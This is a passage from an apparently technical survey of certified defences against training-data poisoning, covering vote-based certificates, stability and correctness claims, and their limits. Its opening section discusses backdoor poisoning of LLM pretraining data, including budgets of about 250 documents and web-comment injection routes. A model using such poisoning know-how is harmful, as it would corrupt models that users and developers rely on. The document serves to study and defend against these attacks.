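That attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000, so more complex behavior may require more poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues still measured some success at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. All their models trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows.

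An attacker trying to lower a model's overall quality seems to need a share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text roughly follows a power law in the poisoning rate. The attack it studies has no target, so it must compete with all the clean data, while a backdoor only has to determine the model's behavior on inputs that contain the trigger.

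An attacker's reach could also grow with the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments that outsiders post on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. After accounting for comments lost to text extraction and quality filters, they estimated that about 0.13% of pages could carry an outsider's text into the training data. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. An attacker who could post everywhere would control a fixed share of the corpus, which is the kind of budget Theorem 3.7 concerns.

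Poisoned text that reaches the training data may have little effect on the final model. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favor one company over another. After clean instruction tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that backdoors were more successful in larger models. The two experiments differ in the behavior, the wording of the poisoned text and the later training, so neither establishes how the necessary poisoning budget grows with model size.

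### What partitioned training would cost

Suppose a developer wants to certify a 13-billion-parameter model's predictions against 250 inserted documents. If a hash function assigns each document to one part, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million tokens per model. Souly and colleagues used about 20 training tokens per parameter, and at that ratio each model would have about 26 million parameters, 1/500 as many as the original.

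Training these small models would take about 1/500 of the original computation, because each pass over the data uses a much smaller model. The main drawback is that the small models would be less capable. To give every model 13 billion parameters and the original amount of data, the developer would need about 130 trillion tokens and 501 times the computation. Each prediction would also take 501 times as much computation. Stable Partition and Vote uses 7b parts, so here it would train 1,750 models on about 150 million tokens each.

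If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, more data does not help. At a poisoning rate of 0.13%, Stable Partition and Vote would train each model on about 110 documents, however large the corpus. The guarantee 42dη is informative at this rate only if the VC dimension d is below about 18, and the VC dimension of a large neural network is far higher.

Combining the vote count with proofs about the individual models, as EnsembleCert does, could reduce the number of models needed. If changing any one model's vote provably took more than 100 documents, five models that all agree would be enough, because an attacker would have to change three votes, which would take at least 303 documents. Each model could then train on 52 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues' failed attempts with 100 documents do not prove that more are needed, and the existing methods for proving how many alterations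 a single model can withstand apply to much smaller networks.

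## What does a claim tell a user whose data may already be poisoned?

The definitions so far are stated in terms of a clean training set and the changes an adversary could make to it. A user has only the observed set, which an adversary may already have altered, and the learner both trains on that set and computes its claims from it. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that training sets now hold millions or even billions of examples, so nobody can ensure that every one is reliable.

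A true claim is still useful when the data has already been poisoned. If the claim is at least as large as the number of examples the adversary altered, training on the clean set would have given the same label.

### From the observed set back to the clean one

Suppose the adversary turned a clean set S into the observed set S′ by replacing at most b examples. Restoring the original examples would turn S′ back into S, also with at most b replacements. A true claim of b on S′ covers every training set within b replacements of S′, including S, so the learner would have given the same label after training on S. Hanneke and colleagues draw this conclusion directly from their definition of the optimal certificate.

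In the seed problem, the voting learner predicts germination at 29.6 degrees by seven votes to two and can make a robustness claim of 2. If at most two of the trials are false, the learner would also have predicted germination from the honest trials. The user doesn't need to know which trials are false, or whether any are.

This argument depends on the unconditional requirement. A successful attack makes the predicted label wrong, and the conditional requirement allows any claim on a wrong label. A learner that meets only the conditional requirement could therefore attach a claim of b to the label that the attack changed.

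The user must supply a bound on the number of alterations, because a claim gives the number that a predicted label would survive, not the number that took place. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter whose operator inspects a small part of the training emails and estimates that up to 2% have the wrong label. With 10,000 training emails, a claim of robustness to 200 label flips would then be enough. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the operator can recognize wrong labels.

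*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) certifies that, with high probability, a model trained on poisoned images labels a test image as a model trained on the original images would. The paper measures an attack by the total change to the images, which is the same whether measured from the original images or from the poisoned ones.

### Added and removed examples

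If the adversary can only add examples, the user has to ask what would happen if some examples were removed from the observed set rather than added to it.

Suppose an adversary adds a false report of germination at 45 degrees to the smallest-range learner's data, and the learner now predicts germination at 40 degrees. Further additions cannot reverse this prediction, because the learner ignores failures and a new success can only widen the range, so the optimal certificate against additions is infinite. That certificate is correct, but it covers only further additions, not the false report already in the data. Removing that report would change the prediction back to failure, so the certificate against removals is 0.

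*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* correctly handles data that may already be poisoned. To defend against up to n added examples, its tool Antidote covers every set the attacker could have started from, which means the observed set and every set left after removing up to n examples from it. With 13 training examples, up to two of them false, there are 92 such sets.

The table gives the alterations of the observed set that a claim must cover for each kind of attack.

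| What the adversary did to the clean set | What the claim must cover |
|---|---|
| replaced up to b examples | replacing up to b examples |
| flipped up to b labels | flipping up to b labels |
| added up to b examples | removing up to b examples |
| removed up to b examples | adding up to b examples |
| inserted and deleted b examples in total | b insertions and deletions in total |

Levine and Feizi avoid the problem by counting insertions and deletions together. Their theorem holds for any training set, so a user can apply it to the observed set and treat the clean set as one of its possible alterations.

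The same care applies to accidental errors. If a dataset may lack up to 20 people from a minority group, Meyer and colleagues consider every dataset with up to 20 more people from that group. If pay records may understate women's salaries by up to $10,000, they consider only higher salaries for women.

### Why most training sets are not enough

Certified PAC learning requires a learner's claims to be true with probability at least 1 − δ over a random clean sample. Once an adversary has altered the data, the observed set is no longer a random sample, and the adversary can try to produce one of the rare sets on which the claims are false.

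As an artificial example, suppose we change a certified learner for the seed problem so that, whenever the trials arrive in strictly increasing order of temperature, it outputs a claim that its predictions would survive the replacement of all its data. Under any distribution, 72 random trials arrive in this order with probability less than one in 10^103, so the change barely affects the learner's guarantee. But all of Gao and colleagues' attack classes let the adversary reorder the data. If no two temperatures are equal, the adversary can make the claims false by sorting the trials, without altering any of them.

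Universal certifying learners rule this out because their claims hold even when an adversary chose the training set. Gao and colleagues define these learners separately, and partition and vote is one of them.

Gao and colleagues' angle-based certificate for linear classifiers holds only if the training set is representative, meaning that every classifier's training error is within ε of its true error. In their numerical example, the adversary may alter a share of the data 100 times as large as ε, which can easily break this assumption.

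Suppose 100,000 training inputs lie evenly spaced around a circle. The true boundary, A, is a line through the centre, and B is a line tilted 3.6 degrees from A. The two lines label 2,000 of the inputs differently. The adversary flips the labels of 999 of these inputs, all close to B. A now makes 999 training errors, B makes 1,001, and every line well between them makes more, so the learner still chooses A.

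For an input 3.59 degrees from A, on the side where the two lines disagree, the angle formula gives a claim of about 1,000. But two more flips would leave A with 1,001 errors and B with 999, so the learner would switch to B and change the label. The largest true claim is therefore at most 1. The formula fails because B's true error is 2%, while its error on the observed set is only about 1%.

A user can still learn something about the clean set from such a claim, through an argument that uses steps from Gao and colleagues' proof. If the clean set was representative and the adversary altered at most b examples, the true boundary makes at most b errors on the observed set. The learned boundary makes no more errors there than the true one, so it makes at most 2b on the clean set. It therefore lies close to the boundary the learner would have found on clean data. The two boundaries agree on the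 input if the angle formula gives more than b after its allowance for sampling error is corrected to εm.

So a claim can be false about the observed set and still lead the user to the right conclusion about the clean one. But that conclusion depends on a separate proof for this learner, on evenly spread inputs and on a representative clean sample. With a universal certifying learner, the user needs only the bound on the number of alterations.

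### Why the clean set needs a margin of 2b

An attack that fails to change a label can still lower the claim on it. For a user to see a claim of b after b alterations, it is enough that the optimal certificate on the clean set is at least 2b:

1. The observed set S′ differs from the clean set S in at most b examples. Since k*(S) ≥ 2b, both sets give the same label.
2. Take any set S″ within b alterations of S′. It is within b + b = 2b alterations of S, so it also gives that label.
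3. Every set within b alterations of S′ therefore gives the same label as S′, which means that k*(S′) ≥ b.

Each alteration changes the optimal certificate by at most one. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018) uses the same fact in privacy research to decide when an algorithm can release an answer without revealing much about any one person's data.

The factor of two is necessary in general. If the voting learner's clean vote is six to three, its optimal certificate is 1. One replacement can make the vote five to four, which lowers the certificate to 0. The label is unchanged, but a user who suspects one false trial can no longer be sure of that.

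The earlier example of Stable Partition and Vote has 700 models and an adversary who may replace 100 trials without reordering them. The table shows two possible votes on clean data and the worst the attack can do to each. It uses Hanneke and colleagues' formula for the claim.

| Votes on clean data | Claim | Votes after 100 replacements | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 584 to 116 | 233 | 484 to 216 | 133 |
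| 500 to 200 | 149 | 400 to 300 | 49 |

The label stays the same in both rows, but only the first row's final claim is large enough for a user who suspects 100 false trials. On average over training sets, at least 91.7% of inputs get a correct label with a vote at least as clear as the one in the first row. The earlier 8.3% bound on targeted risk therefore also limits how often this user fails to get both a correct label and a large enough claim.

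Published certificates need the same adjustment, because experimenters compute them on clean training data. Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 509 insertions or deletions on MNIST. After an attack of 254, at least half of the test images would still have a correct label and a claim of at least 255, which is enough to cover the attack. On CIFAR-10, the median is 9, so the same reasoning works only for attacks of up to 4.

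The adjustment doesn't affect which budgets are possible in the limit, because 2b grows more slowly than m whenever b does. It also doesn't affect targeted risk, which already measures whether the label is correct after an attack of size b. The user needs the extra margin to verify the label's stability from the observed set alone.

### Attacks on the claims themselves

An adversary may prefer to lower the claims without changing the labels. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) demonstrates such an attack on a different kind of certificate, which guarantees that small changes to a test image will not change its predicted label. The attack poisons the training data to shrink these guarantees for a chosen class of images.

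*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies systems that abstain whenever they cannot certify a prediction and pass the case to a fallback, such as a human operator. The attack plants a trigger that makes certification fail. Adding 1% poisoned data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. The adversary can then overload the fallback without causing any wrong labels.

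Altered data affects claims about poisoning less, because each alteration lowers an optimal certificate by at most one. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) notes a similar limit for vote counts, where one poisoned example can change at most one vote. Other lower bounds may fall faster. For instance, a method that tracks ranges of parameters could produce much wider ranges after a few alterations, even though the optimal certificate has hardly changed.

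The limit gives little protection when claims are small. If most claims are below 10, an adversary with a budget of 10 can reduce any of those to 0.

### Choosing which predictions to trust

Meyer and colleagues propose several uses for knowing whether a prediction is stable. An organization could rely on stable predictions with less oversight, and either abstain on fragile ones or send them to a person or another model. It could also give each person the most favourable outcome that any plausible dataset would produce, although this is rarely possible when resources are limited.

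For each person in US data about incomes and mortgage applications, an exact calculation determined whether any set of label errors up to a given size could change a linear classifier's prediction. If up to 1% of training labels may be wrong, 49.3% of the income predictions and 38.7% of the mortgage predictions could change. At 0.1%, the figures are 8.9% and 6.1%. The calculation took only about 37 seconds for 1,000 people because the classifier's score is again a weighted vote of the training labels.

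Sending so many cases to reviewers would be expensive, and many of the predictions would be right. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 300 of the 350 fragile predictions are correct. A low claim means an attack could have changed the label, which is weak evidence that one did.

Reviewers with limited time could start with the smallest claims. Meyer and colleagues do not propose this ordering, but it follows from the symmetry argument. If b alterations changed a label, any true claim for that label on the observed set must be below b. So if reviewers check every prediction with a claim of 20 or less, they will see every label that an attack of up to 21 alterations could have changed. If claims on wrong labels were exaggerated, reviewers would reach some of those labels last.

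### Comparing systems

Researchers also use individual claims to compare defences. *Run-Off Election* (2023), which improves on partition and vote, reports the certified fraction, another name for certified accuracy. This measure is valid under the conditional requirement alone, because it ignores wrong labels.

Comparisons of stability between groups need the unconditional requirement, because they count wrong predictions too. Meyer and colleagues found that income predictions were stable more often for men than for women in four of the five states they studied, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Exaggerated robustness claims on wrong predictions could hide such a difference, especially if the learner made more mistakes about one group.

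*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* suggests using certificates to examine existing defences and benchmarks, since its method works with unmodified training. But a low score may result from a loose proof rather than a fragile model.

### Investigating a wrong prediction

Suppose a bank discovers that it wrongly refused a loan and suspects that someone tampered with its records. If the prediction came with a true claim of 50, and at most 50 records are false, the honest records would have led to the same refusal, so tampering did not cause the mistake. The bank should then look for another explanation, such as too few similar applicants in the data or an unsuitable model.

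A claim that meets only the conditional requirement is useless here, because the investigation starts from a wrong label.

The same reasoning applies to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data and also adds a trigger to the test input. Wang and Feizi note that partition and vote protects against these attacks if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. A sufficient claim on an input with a trigger shows that training on the clean set would have produced the same label for that input. If that label is wrong, the trigger may have caused the error without poisoned training data.

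With a small claim, the bank still cannot tell whether false records changed the decision. It could then search for those records and, if it finds them, retrain without them using the same random seed. If the decision changes, the false records mattered. The claim is most useful when the bank cannot find the false records or cannot tell whether there are any.

### When an average guarantee is enough

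Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that, for decisions about who receives a loan or parole, guarantees about individuals are more suitable than guarantees about a whole population. For many other uses, a bound on targeted risk is enough without individual guarantees. A spam filter's operator, for example, may care only about the total number of misplaced messages. If targeted risk is at most 1%, the operator can expect no more than 10,000 errors in a million messages, even if an adversary could choose a separate attack for each one.

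This works only while the messages come from the distribution that the guarantee assumes. If spammers learn which messages the filter gets wrong and send only those, the average error can rise far above 1%. Lorenz and colleagues make a similar point about certificates for test inputs. A score measured before deployment becomes irrelevant if an adversary later changes which inputs the system receives, but a certificate computed for each input still holds.

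## What would it take to guarantee that the label itself is correct?

Balcan, Blum and colleagues point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) that a learner can attach a true stability claim of any size to each prediction by answering "negative" to every input, whatever its training data.

This objection doesn't affect the theorems about certified learning. In the seed problem, suppose all temperatures between 0 and 50 degrees are equally likely. The seed fails at 60% of them, so a learner that always predicts failure has a certified correctness of 60% at every budget. A certified learner must reach 1 − ε, so this one doesn't qualify. But a user sees only one prediction and its robustness claim. At 20 degrees, the learner would give the wrong label with a true robustness claim of a million.

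### A claim about correctness

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a robustly reliable learner, which makes claims about the label itself. For each input x, it returns a label and a number k. The label must be correct whenever two assumptions hold:

- The adversary altered at most k training examples.
- The true function belongs to a class of predictors chosen in advance.

The learner may also abstain. A learner that always abstains meets the definition, so the aim is to make large claims for as many inputs as possible. The claims refer to the observed training set, which may already be poisoned. They must hold even if the adversary designed its attack for that particular input. In the strongest version of the definition, they must hold for every possible training set.

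### Comparing the best predictor for each label

For each possible label of x, the learner of Balcan and colleagues looks at the predictors in the class that give x that label and finds the fewest errors any of them makes on the observed training set. It outputs the label with the lower error count and sets its robustness claim to one less than the higher count. If the counts are equal, it abstains.

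The earlier seed data had 12 successes below 15 degrees and 28 above. Suppose there were 100 trials in all, so 60 were failures. Of these, 20 were below the lowest success and 40 were above the highest, and 30 of those 40 were below 45 degrees. The highest success was at 29.8 degrees, and the next failure was at 30.3.

| Temperature | Fewest errors if the seed germinates there | Fewest errors if it fails there | Output |
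|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 0 | 12 | germination, claim 11 |
| 30.1 degrees | 0 | 0 | abstain |
| 45 degrees | 30 | 0 | failure, claim 29 |

As before, a range that excludes 15 degrees misses at least 12 successes. A range that includes 45 degrees must either cover the 30 failures below it or miss all 40 successes.

If the adversary altered at most k examples, the true function makes at most k errors on the observed set. When the learner claims k, every predictor that gives x the other label makes at least k + 1 errors. The true function cannot be one of them, so the output label is correct.

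The lower count can also show that an assumption is false. If even the best predictor in the class makes five errors, then either the adversary altered at least five examples or the true function lies outside the class. A user who assumed that the class contains the true function and that at most three examples were altered would then know that at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

A correctness claim does not imply that the learner would repeat its answer after k further alterations. At 15 degrees the correctness claim is 11, but relabelling the six nearest successes below 15 as failures would leave both counts at six, and the learner would abstain. No range fits the altered dataset perfectly, so it cannot be the clean one. A stability claim has to cover every nearby dataset, while a correctness claim has to cover only those that some predictor in the class fits perfectly.

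### Which inputs can a learner cover?

An input is covered at budget b if the learner labels it correctly with a robustness claim of at least b after every attack on the clean data within that budget. Balcan and colleagues prove that their learner covers exactly the inputs on which all predictors close to the true function agree. A predictor is close if it differs from the true function on at most 2b of the clean training examples.

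Any predictor that mislabels one of these inputs differs from the true function on at least 2b + 1 clean examples. The attack alters at most b of these, so the predictor makes at least b + 1 errors on the observed set, while the true function makes at most b. The learner therefore outputs the correct label for these inputs and claims robustness of at least b.

No other learner whose claims hold for every training set can cover more. Suppose a predictor h′ is close to the true function h* but gives x the other label. The adversary flips the labels of half the training points where h′ and h* disagree. The resulting data is within b alterations of both the clean data and the data that would have been clean if h′ were the true function. Either function could therefore be the true one under the assumptions, but they give x different labels. Whichever label the learner chose, a claim of b would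 be false in one of the two cases.

As with stability claims, an input needs a margin of 2b on the clean data. Letting the learner fail on a small share γ of clean samples can raise average coverage by only about 2γ.

With many trials and 1% poisoning, either limit of a range close to the true one can be off by up to one degree. The learner therefore covers every temperature more than one degree from both limits, which is about 92% of temperatures.

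Balcan and colleagues also calculate the coverage for linear classifiers when the inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball and the boundaries pass through its centre. They use the disagreement coefficient, which limits how fast the region of disagreement grows. If it is θ, predictors that each differ from the true function on at most a share r of inputs can disagree among themselves on at most a share θr. Here θ is at most π√d, so the uncovered share is at most

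π√d · (2η + ε),

where ε allows for sampling error. With 1% poisoning, nine dimensions and ε = 0.1%, this is π × 3 × 0.021, or 19.8%, so the learner covers over 80% of inputs. Calculating the region directly from the angles gives about 86%. By the usual estimate of d/ε², this takes about nine million examples. In 100 dimensions, the same formula guarantees a coverage of only 34%.

A user who does not know the true function can still estimate coverage from the observed data. If the adversary altered at most b examples, any input whose claim on that data is at least 3b is covered at budget b. The user can therefore collect unlabelled inputs and count how many have claims of at least 3b. Balcan and colleagues suggest such a check for federated learning, in which many computers train a model together. An attacker who controls some of those computers might be able to restart training with new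 false data for each target.

### What the guarantee costs

A correctness claim requires an assumption about the true function, unlike a true stability claim, which any robust learner can make without extra data. How much the correctness guarantee reduces coverage depends on the class. For linear classifiers on evenly spread inputs, the loss is modest, and the uncovered share grows in proportion to √d·η, as it does for the stability claims of Gao and colleagues.

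For temperature ranges, the learner can lose all coverage. Suppose the seed germinates only between 20 and 20.5 degrees, which is 1% of the temperatures. At 1% poisoning, a tiny range anywhere else differs from the true one on only slightly more than 1% of inputs, which is within the permitted 2%. With enough trials, the learner therefore covers no temperature, not even 45 degrees, although always predicting failure would be right 99% of the time.

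More data solves this problem only if the poisoning rate falls. Even then, no fixed number of trials is enough for every true range, because some ranges are so narrow that the trials will probably miss them. Temperature ranges are still robustly learnable when the poisoning budget is small enough, so the equivalence between robust and certified learning doesn't extend to correctness claims, even without poisoning.

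A learner that is allowed a few mistakes can achieve much greater coverage. In one line of work, a learner labels a stream of random inputs into which an adversary inserts its own inputs with correct labels. The learner may abstain, but it is penalized for abstaining on the random inputs. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds for this setting. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) determines which trade-offs between mistakes and abstentions are possible when the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. The result holds for every class whose VC dimension is below the square root of the number of rounds, including temperature ranges.

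The assumption about the true function can also fail without any sign in the data. If the seed germinated everywhere between 10 and 30 degrees except in a narrow gap around 15, the 100 trials above could look exactly the same. The learner would still claim 11 for germination at 15 degrees, and the label would be wrong even if no trial had been corrupted, although a stability claim for the same label would remain true.

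Balcan and colleagues relax this assumption to cover data that no predictor in the class fits perfectly. The user states how many errors the best predictor may make on the clean data, and the learner subtracts that number from its claim. If the user allows three errors, the claim at 15 degrees falls from 11 to 8. The label then agrees with every predictor in the class that makes at most three errors on the clean data, so it can be wrong only if all those predictors are wrong too.

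The learner is also computationally demanding, because it needs a new search for each test input and each label. For each search, it can add m + 1 copies of the test input with that label to the training set, then run any algorithm that minimizes training error. The added copies force the best predictor to give the input that label. For linear classifiers, no efficient algorithm for this minimization is known in general.

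For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues avoid the search when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution. They use an earlier algorithm to find a classifier whose error is at most a constant times η, then certify the inputs that are far enough from its boundary and not too far from the centre of the distribution. The method takes polynomial time and leaves a share of the inputs of order √d·η uncertified, up to logarithmic factors. But it assumes a weaker adversary, who controls a random share of the examples instead of choosing which ones to alter.

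If labels are hard to obtain, a learner can request fewer by asking for one only when the predictors still under consideration disagree about it. Balcan and colleagues show that this gives the same optimal coverage with about θ(ηm + d) labels, up to logarithmic factors, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and d is the VC dimension. An adversary who knows the rule can use its whole budget on the first labels the learner requests, so the reduction is large only when η is small.

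### Very flexible classes

If two predictors in the class both fit the training data perfectly but disagree on x, the learner must abstain. With a flexible enough class, this happens for almost every new input.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, study how many labelled examples it takes to rule out every function in a class except the true one. They consider threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each compare a weighted sum with a threshold. If a circuit with s gates computes the true function, one added gate can detect any chosen input and reverse the output there, leaving all other outputs unchanged. So when the class allows s + 1 gates, identifying the true function takes a labelled example of every possible input.

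The same construction applies to individual labels. For any input missing from the training set, some circuit with s + 1 gates fits all the data but mislabels that input. A robustly reliable learner for this class must therefore abstain on every new input. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind current language models) when the transformer is given one more attention head and six more coordinates in its internal state.

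Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, respond by ranking functions by complexity. The user supplies a test input and a poisoning budget b. The learner finds the simplest function that makes at most b errors on the training data and outputs its label for the input. It then finds the simplest function within the same error limit that gives the input a different label. The first label is correct if at most b training examples are mislabeled and the true function is simpler than this second function.

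For functions of temperature, complexity could be the number of times the outcome switches between failure and germination as temperature rises. A single range has two changes. In the 100 trials above, a function that predicts failure at 15 degrees with at most 11 errors needs a gap in the range, which brings the number of changes to four. With a budget of 11, the learner can therefore guarantee germination at 15 degrees if the true function has fewer than four changes. The true function no longer has to be a range, but the guarantee still fails if the seed has a hidden gap at 15 degrees.

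Blum and Saless give an example with positive and negative points on a line. A function must switch between positive and negative at least seven times to fit these points perfectly. The table shows what the learner can guarantee about one test point.

| False examples allowed | Label | Fewest changes that fit | The label is correct if the true function has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | 7 | fewer than 9 changes |
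| 2 | positive | 3 | fewer than 5 changes |
| 5 | positive | 1 | fewer than 2 changes |
| 7 | negative | 0 | no changes |

As the budget grows, simpler functions fit within the error limit, so the guarantee covers fewer possible true functions. At a budget of seven, the label also changes, because a function that is negative everywhere now fits within the limit.

The adversary here can add examples but not replace them, so it cannot remove the clean examples that contradict a wrong predictor. The clean data therefore need a margin of b instead of 2b. If the true function changes value c times, on the order of (b + 1)c/ε clean examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to cover a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. This result requires an interval of probability at least ε/(2c) on each side of every change, which rules out very narrow ranges.

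This is because, with this much data, each of these intervals probably contains at least b + 1 honest examples. A function with at most b errors must label at least one of them correctly in each interval, so it must change near every true change. If it has only c changes, it cannot change anywhere else.

Another measure of complexity depends only on the distance from the test input to the nearest input with a different true label, so it places no limit on the function as a whole. Suppose a user allows for up to two false trials and wants a prediction at 22 degrees, and the three closest reported germinations are all within 0.4 degrees of that temperature. At least one of those three reports must be true. If the outcome does not change within 0.4 degrees of 22, the seed must also germinate at 22.

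This argument works for any number of labels and needs only the distances to the training examples. But the user has to know something about the true function near the input, and cannot confirm it from the training data. When complexity is measured by the number of changes, Blum and Saless prepare tables during training so that each prediction takes time proportional to b. The computation is much harder for some other measures. For example, if complexity depends on the distance between differently labelled examples throughout the dataset, finding the best guarantee is NP-hard with three or more labels.

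*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies a similar restriction to image classifiers. The method keeps a network's learned features fixed and considers every final layer whose scores change no faster than a set rate as the features change. It labels an image only if all the final layers that fit the labelled examples agree on the label. In experiments on photographs and house numbers, it could label part of the test set from a small number of labelled images. Agreement guarantees a correct label only under further assumptions, and the guarantee does not account for poisoned examples.

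### Proofs made of training examples

A user would normally need the whole training set to check a claim that a label is correct. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) looks for a small subset that is enough to prove the label. A subset does this if every predictor in the class that makes at most b errors on it gives the input that label. A doctor could then examine the few patient records that support a recommended treatment.

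In the seed problem, one honest success below 15 degrees and one above prove that the seeds germinate at 15 degrees. If up to b trials may be false, b + 1 successes on each side are enough, because if the germination range excluded 15 degrees, all b + 1 successes on at least one side would have to be false. The 100 trials described earlier include 12 successes below 15 degrees, so a proof that allows for 11 false trials would use 24 successes, 12 on each side.

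How long these proofs must be depends on the hollow star number s₀, not the VC dimension. s₀ is the size of the largest set of labelled examples that no predictor in the class fits, but where removing any single example leaves a set that some predictor fits. For temperature ranges, the largest such set is a success, a failure and a success in order of temperature, so s₀ is 3. Proofs can be long even when the VC dimension is small. Suppose exactly one of n boxes contains a prize. This class has VC dimension 1, but proving that the prize is in the last box requires opening all n − 1 others.

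Blum and colleagues show that if a random sample can prove a label correct, a large enough one almost always contains a proof that uses at most (b + 1)(s₀ − 1) examples. This is the smallest bound that holds in all cases.

| Class | Examples in the proof if none are false | Examples if up to b are false |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature ranges | 2 | 2(b + 1) |
| Linear classifiers through the origin, d dimensions | d | d(b + 1) |
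| One prize among n boxes | n − 1 | (n − 1)(b + 1) |

For linear classifiers in nine dimensions, a proof that allows for 100 false examples would therefore need at most 909 training examples, however large the training set.

The argument splits a large sample into parts, at least 2b + 1 of which can each prove the label. The adversary can corrupt at most b of them, which leaves at least b + 1 uncorrupted proofs of at most s₀ − 1 examples each. A predictor that makes at most b errors across these proofs makes none on at least one of them, so it must give the correct label.

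For training sets that are not random samples, the proofs may have to be longer. For linear classifiers, the best known upper bound on their length is (d + b) raised to a power proportional to b, while the lower bound is of order bd. Blum and colleagues leave this gap open.

They also determine how much data it takes before a proof exists. For an input x, let ε_x be the smallest probability with which a predictor that mislabels x disagrees with the true function. The number of examples needed is of order

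(b + d·log(1/ε_x) + log(1/δ)) / ε_x,

where d is the VC dimension, and no general bound can be better by more than a constant factor. A range that excludes 15 degrees must miss everything from 10 to 15, or 10% of the temperatures, so ε_x is 10% there. At 10.5 degrees it is only 1%, so a proof takes at least ten times as many trials. If the true range covers just 0.1% of temperatures, ε_x is at most 0.1% everywhere outside it, which is why narrow ranges are so hard to certify.

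### New populations and altered test inputs

A correctness claim does not depend on how likely its input is. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) use this in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* to study learners whose test inputs come from a different distribution than their training data. They assume that the training data is unpoisoned and that the hypothesis class contains the true function.

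Each claim stays valid under the new distribution, but the share of inputs with a claim can change. A learner trained on temperatures from 0 to 50 degrees can probably guarantee every prediction if a farmer plants seeds only between 12 and 28 degrees, but it may guarantee almost none if the field's temperature always stays within a tenth of a degree of 10. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues bound this loss of guarantees with a version of the disagreement coefficient that measures closeness to the true function under the old distribution and disagreement under the new one.

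They also allow an adversary to alter the test input itself. The learner then returns a label and a radius, and guarantees that the label is correct for the original input if the adversary moved it by less than that radius. Suppose honest trials include successful germination at 10.5 and 29.8 degrees, and someone reports a test temperature of 15. If the report is wrong by less than 4.5 degrees, the original temperature lies between the two successes, so the seed germinates there. At a reported 11 degrees, the radius is only half a degree.

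## Does the same distinction arise for attacks on test inputs?

The two requirements on claims also apply when the adversary alters the test input instead of the training data. A claim then specifies how far the input could move without changing the predicted label, and it can again be true even if that label is wrong. Checking the claim requires no retraining because the predictor stays fixed.

### Robust learning when the input can move

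For each input x, let U(x) be the set of inputs the adversary could submit in its place, including x itself. For a photograph, this might be every image whose pixels differ from the original by a small total amount. The robust risk of a predictor h is the probability that some allowed change leads to a wrong label:

Robust risk(h) = Pr( h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ).

A class is robustly PAC learnable if, given enough clean examples, a learner can, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a predictor whose robust risk is within ε of the lowest in the class. In the realizable setting, that lowest risk is zero.

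The label y belongs to the original input, so even the true function can have a positive robust risk. Suppose an adversary can shift a reported temperature by up to one degree in the seed problem, and all temperatures from 0 to 50 degrees are equally likely. The seed germinates at 10.5 degrees, but if the adversary reports 9.8, the true range of 10 to 30 wrongly predicts that it won't. The adversary can cause an error like this at any temperature within a degree of either limit. Those temperatures cover 4 of the 50 degrees, so the true range has a robust risk of 8%.

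*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever changes the adversary can make. For some of these classes, however, every proper learner fails.

Their counterexample uses 300 inputs that lie far apart. Each predictor in the class labels everything near these inputs positive, except for 100 isolated points, each close to a different input. No two predictors share an exceptional point. Test inputs come only from the 200 inputs that one particular predictor labels robustly.

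A learner given 100 examples sees only positive labels, which do not show which other inputs can occur. Any predictor it picks from the class has weak spots near 100 inputs. Averaged over the possible choices of the 200 test inputs, at least 50 of them are near a weak spot, so the average robust risk is at least 25%. An improper learner can predict positive everywhere and make no errors. The full class is built with a group of inputs like this for every sample size, so no amount of data is enough for a proper learner, even though the VC dimension is 1.

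In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) concludes that robust learning needs methods beyond minimizing the training error. The number of examples the general improper learner needs may grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

Proper learning is still possible in many ordinary cases. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) defines a predictor's margin area as the set of inputs at which an allowed change alters the predictor's label. If the class of all margin areas also has finite VC dimension, minimizing the robust loss on the training set is enough. Linear classifiers meet this condition when the adversary can move an input by up to a fixed distance.

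### What carries over from poisoning

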